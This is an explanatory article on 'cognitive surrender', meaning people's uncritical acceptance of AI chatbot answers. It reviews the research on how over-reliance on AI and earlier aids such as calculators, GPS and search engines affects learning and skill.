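# Cognitive surrender: over-reliance on AI when a task gets hard, and the evidence on skill loss

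## What cognitive surrender means

Cognitive surrender means adopting an AI system's output as one's own answer with minimal scrutiny. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School introduced the term in January 2026. Researchers and journalists now use it to discuss what happens to people's reasoning and skills when a chatbot such as ChatGPT can do a task for them.

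A student might be asked for homework how the final price of a coat compares with the original if a shop raises the price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. The student reads the question twice, cannot see how to start, pastes it into a chatbot and copies out the answer, which is that the coat ends up 4% cheaper. The answer is correct, but the student does not know why and would have copied a wrong one just as readily.

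### Asking early and accepting unchecked

The student asked for help at the first sign of difficulty, then accepted the reply without checking it. In everyday talk about cognitive surrender, people treat these as one act, but either can happen alone, and only the second is surrender. A classmate might paste the problem in at once, then check the reply by working through the example of a £100 coat. The price rises to £120, then falls by a fifth of that, £24, to £96. That classmate asked early but did not surrender. Another might work at the problem for half an hour, give up after many failed attempts, and surrender by copying the chatbot's answer without checking it.

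A person who asks AI for the solution itself (answer-seeking use) has much less left to do than one who asks for a hint or for comments on an attempt.

Melinda Medina, who has taught in New York City for 13 years, gives a classroom example of the early request in *Protecting Student Cognition in the Age of AI* (2026). She recalls asking an 11th-grade English class how the novelist Kate Chopin uses irony. One student replied, "I use ChatGPT. How am I supposed to know that?" Medina complains that many of the students no longer try. This is one teacher's anecdote, and it doesn't show anyone accepting an AI's answer about Chopin.

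News coverage has broadened the phrase in the same way. In September 2026 a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported on the use of AI, and headlines such as The Star's *MIT report warns AI is causing 'cognitive surrender'* (2026) followed. According to 정승필 (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, the committee warned that students who lean on AI at the slightest difficulty can wrongly believe they have learned. This warning is mostly about when students ask and what they believe afterwards. The difference matters in practice because a rule that makes students wait before consulting a chatbot could reduce early requests and still leave every answer unchecked.

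### The definition and its origin

Shaw and Nave (2026) describe cognitive surrender in two ways in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. The abstract describes it as "adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny" in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. Later, the paper describes it as a "behavioral and motivational tendency to defer judgment, effort, and responsibility" to the AI, particularly when the output is fluent and confident. The first description can apply to a single act, whereas a tendency would show only over many occasions. The single act is easier to test, because an experimenter can plant a wrong answer and count how many people adopt it.

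Researchers can't observe scrutiny directly, so they have to infer its absence. The signs Shaw and Nave propose are low rates of override (rejecting the AI's answer after consulting it), short justifications, and high confidence even in wrong answers. Agreement with a correct answer is weak evidence of surrender, since someone who checked it carefully would also agree. Shaw and Nave call this "verify-then-adopt". They also distinguish surrender from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a defined part of a task and keeps directing the rest.

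Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice in some settings, such as risk assessment. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, that the next research question is when it is good to outsource thought to AI. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), a paper about software teams, treats surrender as something people may do on purpose, trading understanding of their own code for speed. It warns that the loss of understanding builds up unseen even when the trade is deliberate.

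Shaw and Nave dated their preprint 11 January 2026, and other researchers took up the term within months. Rismanchian and colleagues, for example, use it in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) to interpret how students' work on mathematics problems changed. The sociologist Peter Berger had used the phrase much earlier, in *Secular Theology and the Rejection of the Supernatural* (1977), for theologians who translated their whole tradition into secular language. In *Responses to Peter Berger* (Gilkey, Ogden and Tracy, 1978), Langdon Gilkey, one of the theologians Berger criticized, dismissed it as vague and polemical.

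### Intuition and deliberation

Shaw and Nave's definition rests on a distinction that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). System 1 is fast, effortless intuition. In the coat problem, it suggests that a 20% rise followed by a 20% cut returns the price to where it began. System 2 is slow, effortful reasoning, such as working out a fifth of £120 and finding that the intuitive answer is wrong. On this account, people begin with intuition and start to deliberate when they notice a conflict or feel unsure. Surrender happens at that point. The student feels unsure, which would ordinarily prompt some reasoning, but the chatbot's reply removes the doubt first. Shaw and Nave call the AI a "System 3", a source of reasoning outside the brain.

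Shaw and Nave acknowledge that critics of the two-system picture doubt that mental processes divide so neatly into two types. The idea of surrender can hold whoever is right, because it requires only that people sometimes work on an answer and sometimes take it as given, and psychologists on both sides accept that they do.

### Why good performance can hide poor learning

The student's correct homework is an example of what psychologists call performance. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015), a review of decades of experiments, defines performance as what an observer can measure during practice or immediately afterwards. It defines learning as relatively permanent changes that carry over to new situations. One can improve while the other gets worse.

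In an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor (2007), participants learned to calculate the volumes of four kinds of solid. Some finished all the practice problems on one solid before starting the next, while others did the same kinds of problem in mixed order. The first group got more right during practice. But a week later, the mixed group solved 63% of new problems and the first group 20%, according to *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011).

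Help during practice can also improve performance at the time but leave people with less skill later. In a 1968 study that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, people learned to follow a moving target with a joystick, and another person physically guided some of them. The guided group did better in training. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched.

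The usual explanation is that some of the effort in practice produces the learning. Recalling a fact or method (retrieval) makes it easier to recall later, and producing an answer instead of reading one often does too. In one experiment, people either reread a prose passage or tried to recall it, with no feedback on what they had missed. The rereaders remembered more after five minutes, but those who had tested themselves remembered more after two days and after a week, even though they had reviewed only the 70% or so of the passage they could recall. Even wrong guesses can help if the right answer follows. In 1994, Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles like these, which slow the work but help people retain what they learn. On the same reasoning, Bjork and Bjork warned in 2011 that people who look up an answer they could have produced themselves miss a valuable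 chance to learn.

"Could have produced" is an important condition. Bjork and Bjork (2020), in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, stress that many difficulties are undesirable, and that a difficulty helps only learners with the background to overcome it. A student who knows how to take 20% of a number will probably gain from struggling with the coat problem, but one who has never met percentages will gain little from struggling longer and may do better to ask for an explanation early.

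Learners are poor judges of what helps them learn. In a survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, about 93% of students rated cramming as better for learning than spacing study out, although the opposite is one of the most reliable findings in memory research. None of these older experiments involved AI, so they give a reason to expect harm from ready-made answers but can't show how much. They do show how to test for it. Assisted performance, which is how well a person does with the chatbot open, may reflect the chatbot more than the person. To find out what the person has learned, researchers take the tool away and measure unassisted performance, preferably after a delay and on problems the person has not seen.

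### How to read the evidence

The strongest evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers use chance to decide who gets the AI. The groups start out alike on average, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the AI. Without randomisation, a gap between users and non-users may only mean that struggling students use chatbots more often.

A randomised trial can establish the causal effect only of what it assigns at random. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes the help that a study assigns from how much of the thinking people then do for themselves. Someone given hints may click through them passively, while someone given a chatbot that provides full solutions may question it closely. In their trials for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly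 chose which of the 1,222 participants had an AI assistant, so the finding that people did worse after losing it is causal. Fan notes that the harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints, but the participants chose what to ask for. Asking for solutions may have done the damage, or people who were already weaker or less interested may have been more likely to ask for them.

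A trial can get closer to an answer by randomising the kind of help people get. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in a school trial that Fan places in the strongest group of studies, gave some pupils an ordinary chatbot and others a guided tutor, a version set up to give hints but not full solutions. The software was assigned at random, but the pupils still decided how hard to think. Fan counts three trials that randomised the form of help and none that randomised how hard people think.

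The same result can look large or small depending on the unit used to report it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people without AI answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with access to a chatbot scored 31.5% on questions where the experimenters had set it to give a wrong answer. The difference is 14.3 percentage points, which is 31% of 45.8, so a headline could describe the same drop as "14 points" or "31%".

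Odds are even easier to misread. Shaw and Nave report that the odds of a correct answer were about fourteen times lower when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, but the share of correct answers fell by only a little more than half, from 71.0% to 31.5%. The two figures differ because odds compare right answers with wrong ones, and because the figure of fourteen comes from a statistical model that also allows for differences between people and between questions.

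To compare studies that used different tests, researchers often divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. The result is Cohen's d:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ SD

Fan gives the effect on unassisted performance in the trials by Liu and colleagues as about −0.42 standard deviations (SD). On an exam with an SD of 15 marks, that would be a loss of roughly 6 marks. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had lost the AI would do better than about 34% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. An effect in SDs doesn't measure how long the harm or benefit lasts. Participants had used the AI for about ten minutes, and a gap of 0.42 SD right after a short session is a different finding from the same gap a month later.

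### From difficulty to skill

As in the coat example, a task becomes difficult, and a person asks an AI for help and accepts the reply, with or without checking it. This may change their persistence (how long they work on the next hard problem before skipping it) and their self-assessment (how well they judge what they can do alone). Later, it may also affect their learning and the skills they already have.

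Each link needs its own evidence. Someone who asks AI for help early may still override a bad answer, and someone who copies one answer may still learn the method from a teacher the next day. The last link also covers two kinds of loss. Deskilling is the loss of an existing ability, as when a doctor who has long relied on software gets worse at reading scans without it. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire an ability because AI did the practice that would have built it, which is the risk for the student with the coat problem.

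## How it differs from using a calculator, a search engine or satellite navigation

In 2008 the writer Nicholas Carr asked in *The Atlantic* whether Google was making us stupid. The psychologists Cash, Kelly and colleagues ask the same about chatbots in *Is AI making us stupid?* (2026), and they class AI with calculators, satellite navigation and the internet as an aid that saves mental work. Shaw and Nave think AI differs from these. With a calculator, "human reasoning stays in charge", Nave says in *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a Wharton Executive Education article about their work, whereas in cognitive surrender the AI makes the decision.

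Hardly anyone checks a calculator's answer. A student who keys in 20% of £120 accepts £24 without scrutiny. If this isn't cognitive surrender, it must be because the student chose which calculation to do. The difference between using a calculator and surrendering to AI therefore depends on who chooses the method as well as who checks the result.

### Routes from a question to an answer

Shaw and Nave give System 3, their name for AI as a source of reasoning, four properties. It runs outside the nervous system, works automatically, draws on patterns in its training data, and responds to the user in real time. A pocket calculator has no training data, so it would not count as System 3.

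A person can take several routes from a question to an answer, depending on which systems they use. Applied to the coat problem, the routes look like this:

| Route | Path | What the student does |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | System 1 | Feels that the two changes cancel out and writes "no change" |
| Deliberation | System 1, then doubt, then System 2 | Starts to write "no change", feels unsure, and works through £100, £120 and £96 |
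| Offloading | System 1 or 2, then AI, then System 1 or 2 | Decides to follow a £100 coat through both changes, asks the chatbot for 20% of £120, and does the rest |
| Surrender | Brief System 1, then AI | Reads the problem, can't see how to start, asks the chatbot and copies "4% cheaper" |
| Autopilot | AI only | Photographs the worksheet without reading it and copies the answers |
| Mixed routes | Various, for example AI, then System 2 | Asks the chatbot first, then tests "4% cheaper" on a £100 coat before writing it down |

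The mixed routes include slower changes, such as the shift in a person's intuitions that Shaw and Nave suggest could follow long exposure to AI answers. A student who has seen enough of these problems might come to feel at once that the coat ends up cheaper, which would be a gain if the AI's answers were right.

Shaw and Nave distinguished surrender from offloading only when someone consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, because every route except intuition can lead to the same correct answer. They counted following the wrong answer as surrender, and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading.

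This measure is rough. It counts people as having offloaded even if they ignored the chatbot's reply and solved the problem alone, and as having surrendered if they checked the reply but made a slip in the checking. The planted answer was also always the intuitive mistake, the equivalent of "no change" for the coat, so some people would have made it unaided. The share who followed a wrong answer therefore overstates how many gave up reasoning they would otherwise have done. The chatbot still clearly misled people, since they scored below those who had no AI.

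### Offloading, automation bias and the extended mind

The psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert set out the standard account of cognitive offloading in 2016. They defined it as any physical action that changes what a task requires "so as to reduce cognitive demand" (quoted in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, 2026). Putting an appointment in a calendar is an example. The definition doesn't require the person to keep thinking about the task or to check the result, so pasting the coat problem into a chatbot and copying the reply also fits it.

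Shaw and Nave use "offloading" more narrowly than Risko and Gilbert do, only for cases in which the person keeps directing the work. They therefore treat surrender as an alternative to offloading, whereas under Risko and Gilbert's definition it is a form of offloading. This difference in usage accounts for part of the dispute over whether surrender is new.

Automation bias is closer to cognitive surrender. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s, largely from work on aircraft cockpits, to describe people who rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information themselves. It leads to errors of omission, such as a pilot missing a problem because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, such as a pilot following a wrong recommendation even though other instruments contradict it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found both kinds in a simulated flight task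 in 1999, where people with a good but imperfect aid monitored the system worse than people with none. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern more generally, with people giving automated advice too much weight, verifying less and inheriting the system's errors.

Shaw and Nave reply that automation bias concerns particular errors, while surrender is a wider disposition in which people stop deliberating. Each can occur without the other. A student who copies a correct answer without thinking has surrendered but made no error, and a pilot who misses a fault that the automation did not flag has made an error but had no answer to surrender to. When a person copies a wrong answer from a chatbot, however, surrender is hard to distinguish from an error of commission. Most of Shaw and Nave's experimental evidence for surrender consists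 of such cases, along with the rise in accuracy when the chatbot was right.

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the theory of the extended mind, in which a tool can be part of a person's mind. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* explains that the theory treats the mind as a hybrid system with many resources, "only some of which are housed in the biological brain". Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook serves the same function as Inga's memory and so counts as part of his mind.

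Otto trusts his notebook without checking it, just as Inga trusts her memory, and on this theory that is a reason to treat the notebook as part of him. Shaw and Nave treat the same lack of checking as a symptom of surrender. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Otto wrote the address down himself after accepting it as true, whereas the student with the coat problem has never considered why the price falls by 4%.

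The philosopher Duncan Pritchard argued in an essay, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that a device can extend what a person knows only if the person has integrated it into their cognitive character, roughly their settled abilities and habits of thought. Pritchard's later paper, from 2026, is titled *Why Technology Doesn't Normally Make You Dumber, but Agentic AI Will*, where agentic AI means systems that plan and carry out many steps by themselves. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* draws on that paper for the idea that a person who offloads a narrow task keeps the "executive cognitive process", the part that decides what the problem needs and how the pieces fit together. Generative AI lets a person offload that process too.

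Pritchard's argument helps explain why people don't mind using a calculator without checking it. A student who asks for 20% of £120 has already decided to track the price of a £100 coat through two changes, and will notice if the final figure makes no sense. But the argument shows only that people can now hand over the executive part, not how often they do. The "will" in the title is a prediction.

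### Hard cases

Shaw and Nave give using GPS as an example of offloading, but elsewhere in the same paper they list following Google Maps through unfamiliar streets among the habits that reflect surrender. Both descriptions can be right, because they depend on the driver. A driver who chooses the destination, lets the device find the way and watches for closed roads is offloading, while one who follows the voice down a flooded lane without looking has surrendered. Both usually arrive at the same time, because on most journeys nothing goes wrong.

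A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis usually can't check the reasoning. Shaw and Nave's definition covers only AI output, so accepting the diagnosis isn't cognitive surrender, but the patient may think no harder than the student with the chatbot. Shaw told Wharton Executive Education that a human expert knows one field and isn't always available. According to the same article, experts show signs of doubt when they give advice, which prompts the listener to weigh it, whereas AI gives confident answers on almost anything.

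These are differences of degree. Some doctors sound certain when they shouldn't, and Shaw and Nave propose that AI systems should display confidence scores or warnings of uncertainty. A stronger difference is that much of the checking on a doctor has happened before the patient walks in. Examiners have tested the doctor, a regulator can strike the doctor off, and the patient can seek a second opinion. Accepting an answer without examining it can be reasonable when there are good grounds for trusting its source. The same would apply to an AI system with a good record on that kind of question, but someone who has never looked for such a record is relying on how the answer sounds.

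Software makes it harder to say what counts as scrutiny. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* treats using a linter, a program that scans code for common mistakes, as ordinary offloading, and accepting AI-written code without coming to understand it as surrender. Many programmers fall between the two, letting an AI write the code and accepting it if it passes automated tests. Testing is a real check, and often a better one than reading the code, but the paper warns that tests can pass while the product does the wrong thing. Programmers who write the tests from a clear idea of what the program should do have shaped the result with their own judgement, but if the AI also wrote the tests, passing them may show only that its code and tests agree.

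Even with good tests, a programmer can know that code works without knowing how. The definition of surrender tends not to distinguish between checking an answer and understanding it. In *Cognitive Surrender*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) describes surrender as the point at which "there is nothing you feel is left to check", a feeling that passed tests can easily produce.

The last case is deferring to a system that people know to be more accurate than they are. Suppose an AI answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly, and a person working alone would get 70. Following the AI every time gives a score of 95. Overriding it raises the score only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce. Someone who corrects all 5 of the AI's errors but wrongly rejects 6 of its correct answers scores 94 and does much more work.

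Following the AI here is sensible, as Shaw and Nave accept, but it still counts as surrender, so surrender isn't always a mistake. However, the calculation includes only the score, not what the person learns. The participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments also had no grounds for such trust, since the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

### What earlier tools did to skill

*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a study of records from the online mathematics platform ALEKS, reports a loss of retained knowledge with generative AI use. It states that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines saved a great deal of effort without this loss, but cites no study to support that claim. Research on calculators mostly supports it, but the evidence on navigation and search is less reassuring.

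Calculators have had the most thorough testing. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (1986), by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart, pooled 79 studies, most comparing pupils who used calculators in lessons with pupils who didn't. Average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally improved their pencil-and-paper skills, except in Grade 4 (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use appeared to hold back basic skills. Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies found gains when pupils could use calculators in the test as well as in lessons. When pupils were tested without calculators, the results were mixed, but calculator use had not hindered the development of their skills.

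These findings come from classrooms where a teacher had planned the lesson and pupils still had to decide what to calculate. They don't show what would have happened if children had used calculators instead of learning arithmetic. The Grade 4 result suggests that timing matters, since even a tool that only does arithmetic may do more harm while a child is still learning the skill it replaces, which is the risk of never-skilling.

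The best-known study of satellite navigation is much smaller. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers for *Habitual Use of GPS Negatively Impacts Spatial Memory During Self-Guided Navigation* (2020). Those with more lifetime experience of GPS had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way through a virtual environment. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* cites the study as a sign of possible long-term effects of offloading. That caution is justified because the follow-up was very small and nobody assigned the drivers to use GPS, so something else in their lives may have changed both their driving habits and their memory.

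*Google Effects on Memory* (2011), by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner, is the usual reference for search engines. It reports four experiments. In one, people typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the statements later recalled more of them than those who believed it would save them. In another, people were asked hard trivia questions and then named the colours in which words appeared on a screen. They were slower with words related to computers, which the researchers took as a sign that hard questions make people think of looking things up.

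The colour-naming result was one of eight that failed to replicate when Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* in 2018. Schooler and Storm replicated the saving result in 2021, but only when people had reason to believe that the computer would save the information reliably. The experiments support the claim that people put less into memory when they expect to have the information later, but not the popular claim that Google has damaged our memories.

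*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes three experiments on offloading, each with 172 participants, by Grinschgl and colleagues. Offloading improved people's performance on the immediate task, but they then did worse on an unexpected memory test. The harm almost vanished when people had to offload but knew the test was coming. The aid alone can't explain the loss, since people who meant to remember the material largely did so while using it.

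In an experiment by Melumad and Yun (2025), described by Cash and colleagues, people learned about a topic through either Google or an AI, then wrote advice for a friend without any help. The AI group spent less time learning and learned less. Their advice was shorter and less distinctive, and raters found it less helpful. Melumad and Yun think this is because people using Google had to open several pages and put the information together themselves, while the AI did this for the other group. Both groups offloaded some work, but the AI group offloaded more of the work that produces learning.

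### Whether chatbots are new in kind

The strongest reason to think so is that a chatbot can choose the method as well as carry it out. To use a calculator on the coat problem, a student must realise that the second 20% applies to the higher price, which is the hard part for most students. A chatbot needs only the original wording. In *A new kind of cognitive tool*, Kelly and Burkell (2025) worry that handing over work in this way could affect students' cognitive development. Even Risko, who helped to define offloading and co-wrote *Is AI making us stupid?*, told TIME (2026) that AI is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours".

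Older tools also chose methods, however. Satellite navigation picks the route, which is most of the thinking in finding one's way. Photomath, a phone app released in 2014, reads an equation through the camera and shows each step of the solution. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* describes how programmers copied solutions they didn't understand from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow well before they could ask an AI. Each of these worked in a limited area or depended on someone having already answered a similar question. A chatbot has neither limit, so the biggest change is in how many kinds of thinking a person can hand over.

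Cash and colleagues see no need for a separate category and treat surrender as the far end of a scale. In their example of a mathematics problem, a student might have the AI submit the answer, review a solution the AI has written, ask for an explanation as well, or ask only for a suggestion about how to begin. Each option leaves the student with a different amount to do, and Cash and colleagues expect the effects on skill to differ accordingly. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a self-reflection tool for AI users, adopts Shaw and Nave's terms but also places offloading and surrender on one spectrum.

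Other researchers have drawn much the same distinction under different names. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) uses "answer offloading" to mean handing over the thinking that a task is meant to develop, and notes that other offloading can free up attention or even help people remember new material. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, contrasts offloading routine work, such as retrieving data, with "cognitive outsourcing", in which a trainee hands over the clinical reasoning itself. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* distinguishes dependent offloading, in which the AI replaces a person's thinking, from autonomous offloading, in which the AI supports it.

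The same distinction appears in many versions, which suggests that it is real. This also weakens the case that Shaw and Nave discovered a new phenomenon, because most of the other versions keep the idea of offloading.

There is still little evidence that dependent and autonomous offloading have different effects. *Family-school autonomy support for children's responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* summarises a three-wave survey of 589 university students and early-career workers. Dependent offloading was associated with lower motivation and worse perceived effects on thinking, while the opposite was true of autonomous offloading. Both had the same immediate benefits, which may be why people find it hard to tell when they are using AI badly. But participants judged the effects on their own thinking, and less motivated people may have been more inclined to let the AI do everything.

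The choice of category also affects what people should worry about. Cash and colleagues distinguish skills, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, from basic abilities, such as working memory and selective attention. They expect people to lose skills that they hand over entirely, but think basic abilities may be harder to damage, mainly because years of research on cognitive training have improved performance only on tasks close to the ones people practised. Abilities that are so hard to raise through practice may be equally hard to lower through lack of it. This inference comes from a different kind of study, and they acknowledge that schooling does seem to produce modest changes in basic abilities. They leave open what decades of AI use, or use from early childhood, might do.

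If they are right, a chatbot could weaken skills in the same way as a calculator, but far more of them at once, including the skill of working out how to approach a problem. That would be a good reason to study chatbots separately, even if cognitive surrender turned out to be the same thing as automation bias.

Shaw and Nave's experiments can't settle whether cognitive surrender differs from what older terms already describe, because they compared people who had a chatbot with people who had no aid. A better test would give people the same wrong answers from different sources, such as a chatbot, a plain automated aid without conversation or explanations, and a human expert. If people checked the chatbot's answers much less than the others, that would be good evidence that its fluency and apparent authority change how people reason. If they checked all three equally rarely, the older terms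 would be enough to describe the behavior.

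## Why people ask AI as soon as a task gets hard

Asking a chatbot for help at the first difficulty can be a reasonable response to how little effort it takes, though it may look lazy.

### The cost of going on and the cost of asking

A student stuck on the coat problem can keep trying or get help. Trying takes time and effort and may lead nowhere. Getting help has its own costs, and the student also loses some practice. A simple rule combines them:

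Ask when: expected cost of going on > cost of asking + value placed on the lost practice

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student measures how unpleasant something is in minutes of tedious work. Asking a teacher is as bad as 12 minutes, because the student has to wait for the next lesson and admit to being stuck. Asking a chatbot is as bad as 1 minute. Asking either one also means losing practice that the student values at 3 minutes. It therefore makes sense to ask the teacher once continuing would be worse than 15 minutes of tedious work, and the chatbot once it would be worse than 4.

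| Point in the problem | Expected cost of going on | Ask a teacher (limit 15)? | Ask a chatbot (limit 4)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading it for the first time | 3 | No | No |
| Failing to see how to start | 6 | No | Yes |
| Still stuck after several attempts | 20 | Yes | Yes |

When a chatbot is available, the student asks it for help at the first difficulty, even though the problem is no harder and the student is no lazier than before.

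When asking AI takes almost no effort, a student's main reason not to ask is the value of the practice. A student who valued it at 10 would keep working even after failing to see how to start, while one who valued it at 0 would ask on first reading the problem. Many students probably undervalue practice because its benefit comes later.

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, explain students' use of AI in much the same way. They draw on the psychologist John Anderson's theory that people adapt to their surroundings by seeking the most immediate reward for the least immediate effort. If a course rewards efficiency and does little at the time to penalise shallow work, handing the thinking to AI may be rational.

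Asking for help can be embarrassing. *Self-Reported AI Usage for Learning in Computer Science Education* (2026) describes "help-seeking threat", the worry that asking for help will damage one's self-esteem. Some students who need help skip the question or write down any answer instead. A chatbot probably reduces that worry, and asking earlier could be an improvement for a student who would otherwise have guessed.

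The same paper distinguishes executive help-seeking, which means asking for the answer, from instrumental help-seeking, which means asking for just enough support to carry on alone. Executive help-seeking is an older term for answer-seeking use. A teacher can decide to give only a hint, but with an ordinary chatbot the student decides how much help to get, and asking for the whole solution takes no more typing than asking for a hint.

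### Changing the price of a request

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people ask AI for help more often when asking is easier. The final sample was 124 US adults with university degrees. They worked on logic puzzles, each with six objects to put in order and five clues that allowed only one correct order. Participants had up to two attempts at a puzzle and then saw the solution. They worked without help for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three randomly assigned conditions, then without help again.

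During the 20 minutes, 42 people had no AI. The other 82 could click a button to reveal the correct position of one object, picked at random. A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents. Each request cost 0.1 points for 43 of these people and 0.18 points for the other 39, a difference of about one cent. Five revealed positions give away the sixth, so a complete solution would cost 0.5 points at the low price and 0.9 points at the high one.

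The "AI" was a simulation that was always right, so the experiment tests when people ask it but can't show whether they would have noticed a wrong answer.

People made 6.67 requests on average at the low price and 3.33 at the high price. The evidence for this doubling is weak. Wu and colleagues tested only for a difference in the direction they expected and accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm, while most researchers would test in both directions and accept 5%. And 33 of the 82 people never used the button, so a few heavy users could have changed the averages a lot.

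The clearest result was in speed after people lost the AI. The low-price group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 in the high-price group and 92 in the group that had never had AI, though all three placed about the same number of objects correctly. The study assigned prices at random, and gaps this large would rarely arise by chance alone. Cheap help seems to have left people slower but no less accurate, while those who paid more did no worse than those who had no help.

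Wu and colleagues also measured correct objects per minute, which combines speed and accuracy. All three groups improved between the first phase and the last, by 1.95 objects per minute without AI, 1.66 with expensive AI and 1.32 with cheap AI. Like the result for the number of requests, the difference between cheap AI and no AI passed only the lenient statistical test.

People's scores with AI help overstated how well they could do alone. Wu and colleagues used each person's rate in the middle phase to predict their rate in the last one. For people who had used the AI, the predictions were too high by 0.22 objects per minute, about 6% of their actual average of 3.42. For people who hadn't, the predictions were too low by 0.15, against an average of 3.86. Some overestimate for the AI users was almost inevitable, because the positions the AI revealed counted towards their middle score.

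People who asked for help may simply have been worse at the puzzles from the start. To allow for this, Wu and colleagues built a statistical model that treats ability as a hidden quantity, visible only imperfectly through accuracy and speed. A person's final ability is their initial ability plus a change. The change depends on where they started and on their "solo share", the fraction of the time on each puzzle that they worked before first asking for help. With the estimates filled in, the expected change is:

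change in ability = 0.67 − 0.53 × initial ability + 0.125 × solo share

Initial ability and solo share are both measured in standard deviations from the average. People who started weaker gained more, and so did people who worked longer before asking. Between two otherwise average people, an extra minute of working alone, out of 20, was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the last phase. When Wu and colleagues replaced solo share with the number of requests, the estimate was almost zero, which suggests that how early people asked mattered more than how often.

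However, participants chose their own solo share, so the model can't show that working alone longer caused the gain. The plausible range for the effect is 0.002 to 0.246, which barely excludes zero, and it includes zero once the model controls for people's condition. Everyone who never asked AI, including the whole group without it, also has a solo share of 100%, so the measure partly reflects whether people asked at all, rather than when.

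### Clicking through to the last hint

Students could get help with little effort long before chatbots. Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University developed Cognitive Tutors, programs that teach subjects such as algebra and geometry step by step. A student who asks for help first gets a general hint, then a more specific one with each click, until the last hint gives the answer. Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues point out in *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning* that such programs track students' behaviour in fine detail, which lets researchers see how students use the help.

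Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger reported in 2000 that students using a geometry tutor often waited too long before asking for a hint, even though help was easy to get. When they did ask, they mostly wanted the last hint, which gave the answer, and skipped the explanation.

In 2004 Ryan Baker and colleagues studied students "gaming the system" in tutoring software, by clicking rapidly through the hints or trying one answer after another until the software accepted one. Students who often did this scored well below others with similar prior knowledge on a later test. No other off-task behaviour in the study was nearly as strongly linked to poor learning. Baker and colleagues thought that helplessness, or a focus on performance over learning, explained gaming better than lack of interest in the material. If so, some students may rush to the answer because they have given up on working it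 out.

Students who go straight to the answer can still learn from it. Benjamin Shih, Koedinger and Richard Scheines found in 2008 that some students treated the last hint as a worked example, and that those who spent more time thinking about it afterwards tended to learn more.

Koedinger and Aleven named the underlying problem the "assistance dilemma" in 2007. A tutor has to give students enough help to keep them from getting stuck, but not so much that they lose the practice. The right amount varies with the student and the step, and they considered how to find it an open problem. The makers of Cognitive Tutors could at least adjust the amount, for example by delaying the last hint. With an ordinary chatbot, students have to decide how much help to get each time they ask.

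Many students choose to see the full solution when an AI tool offers it. *TutorTrace* (Barron, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Kapoor and colleagues of an AI teaching assistant with an optional "See Solution" control that was always available. Half of the 885 students used it on at least one problem, and 14% used it on all three.

### Using an aid when memory would pay more

To apply the rule for asking, people must estimate how hard it would be to continue alone, and they can get this wrong. Sam Gilbert and colleagues studied a similar choice in 2020 with a memory game. For each item they remembered, participants could earn the full reward unaided or a smaller reward with reminders.

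Suppose people earn 10 points for each item they remember alone and 5 for each item they remember with reminders. Someone who can remember 6 of 10 items alone would earn 60 points that way, but only 50 by using reminders to get all 10. In decisions of this kind, people still tended to choose reminders, even with money at stake. Advice about which option was likely to earn more removed the bias.

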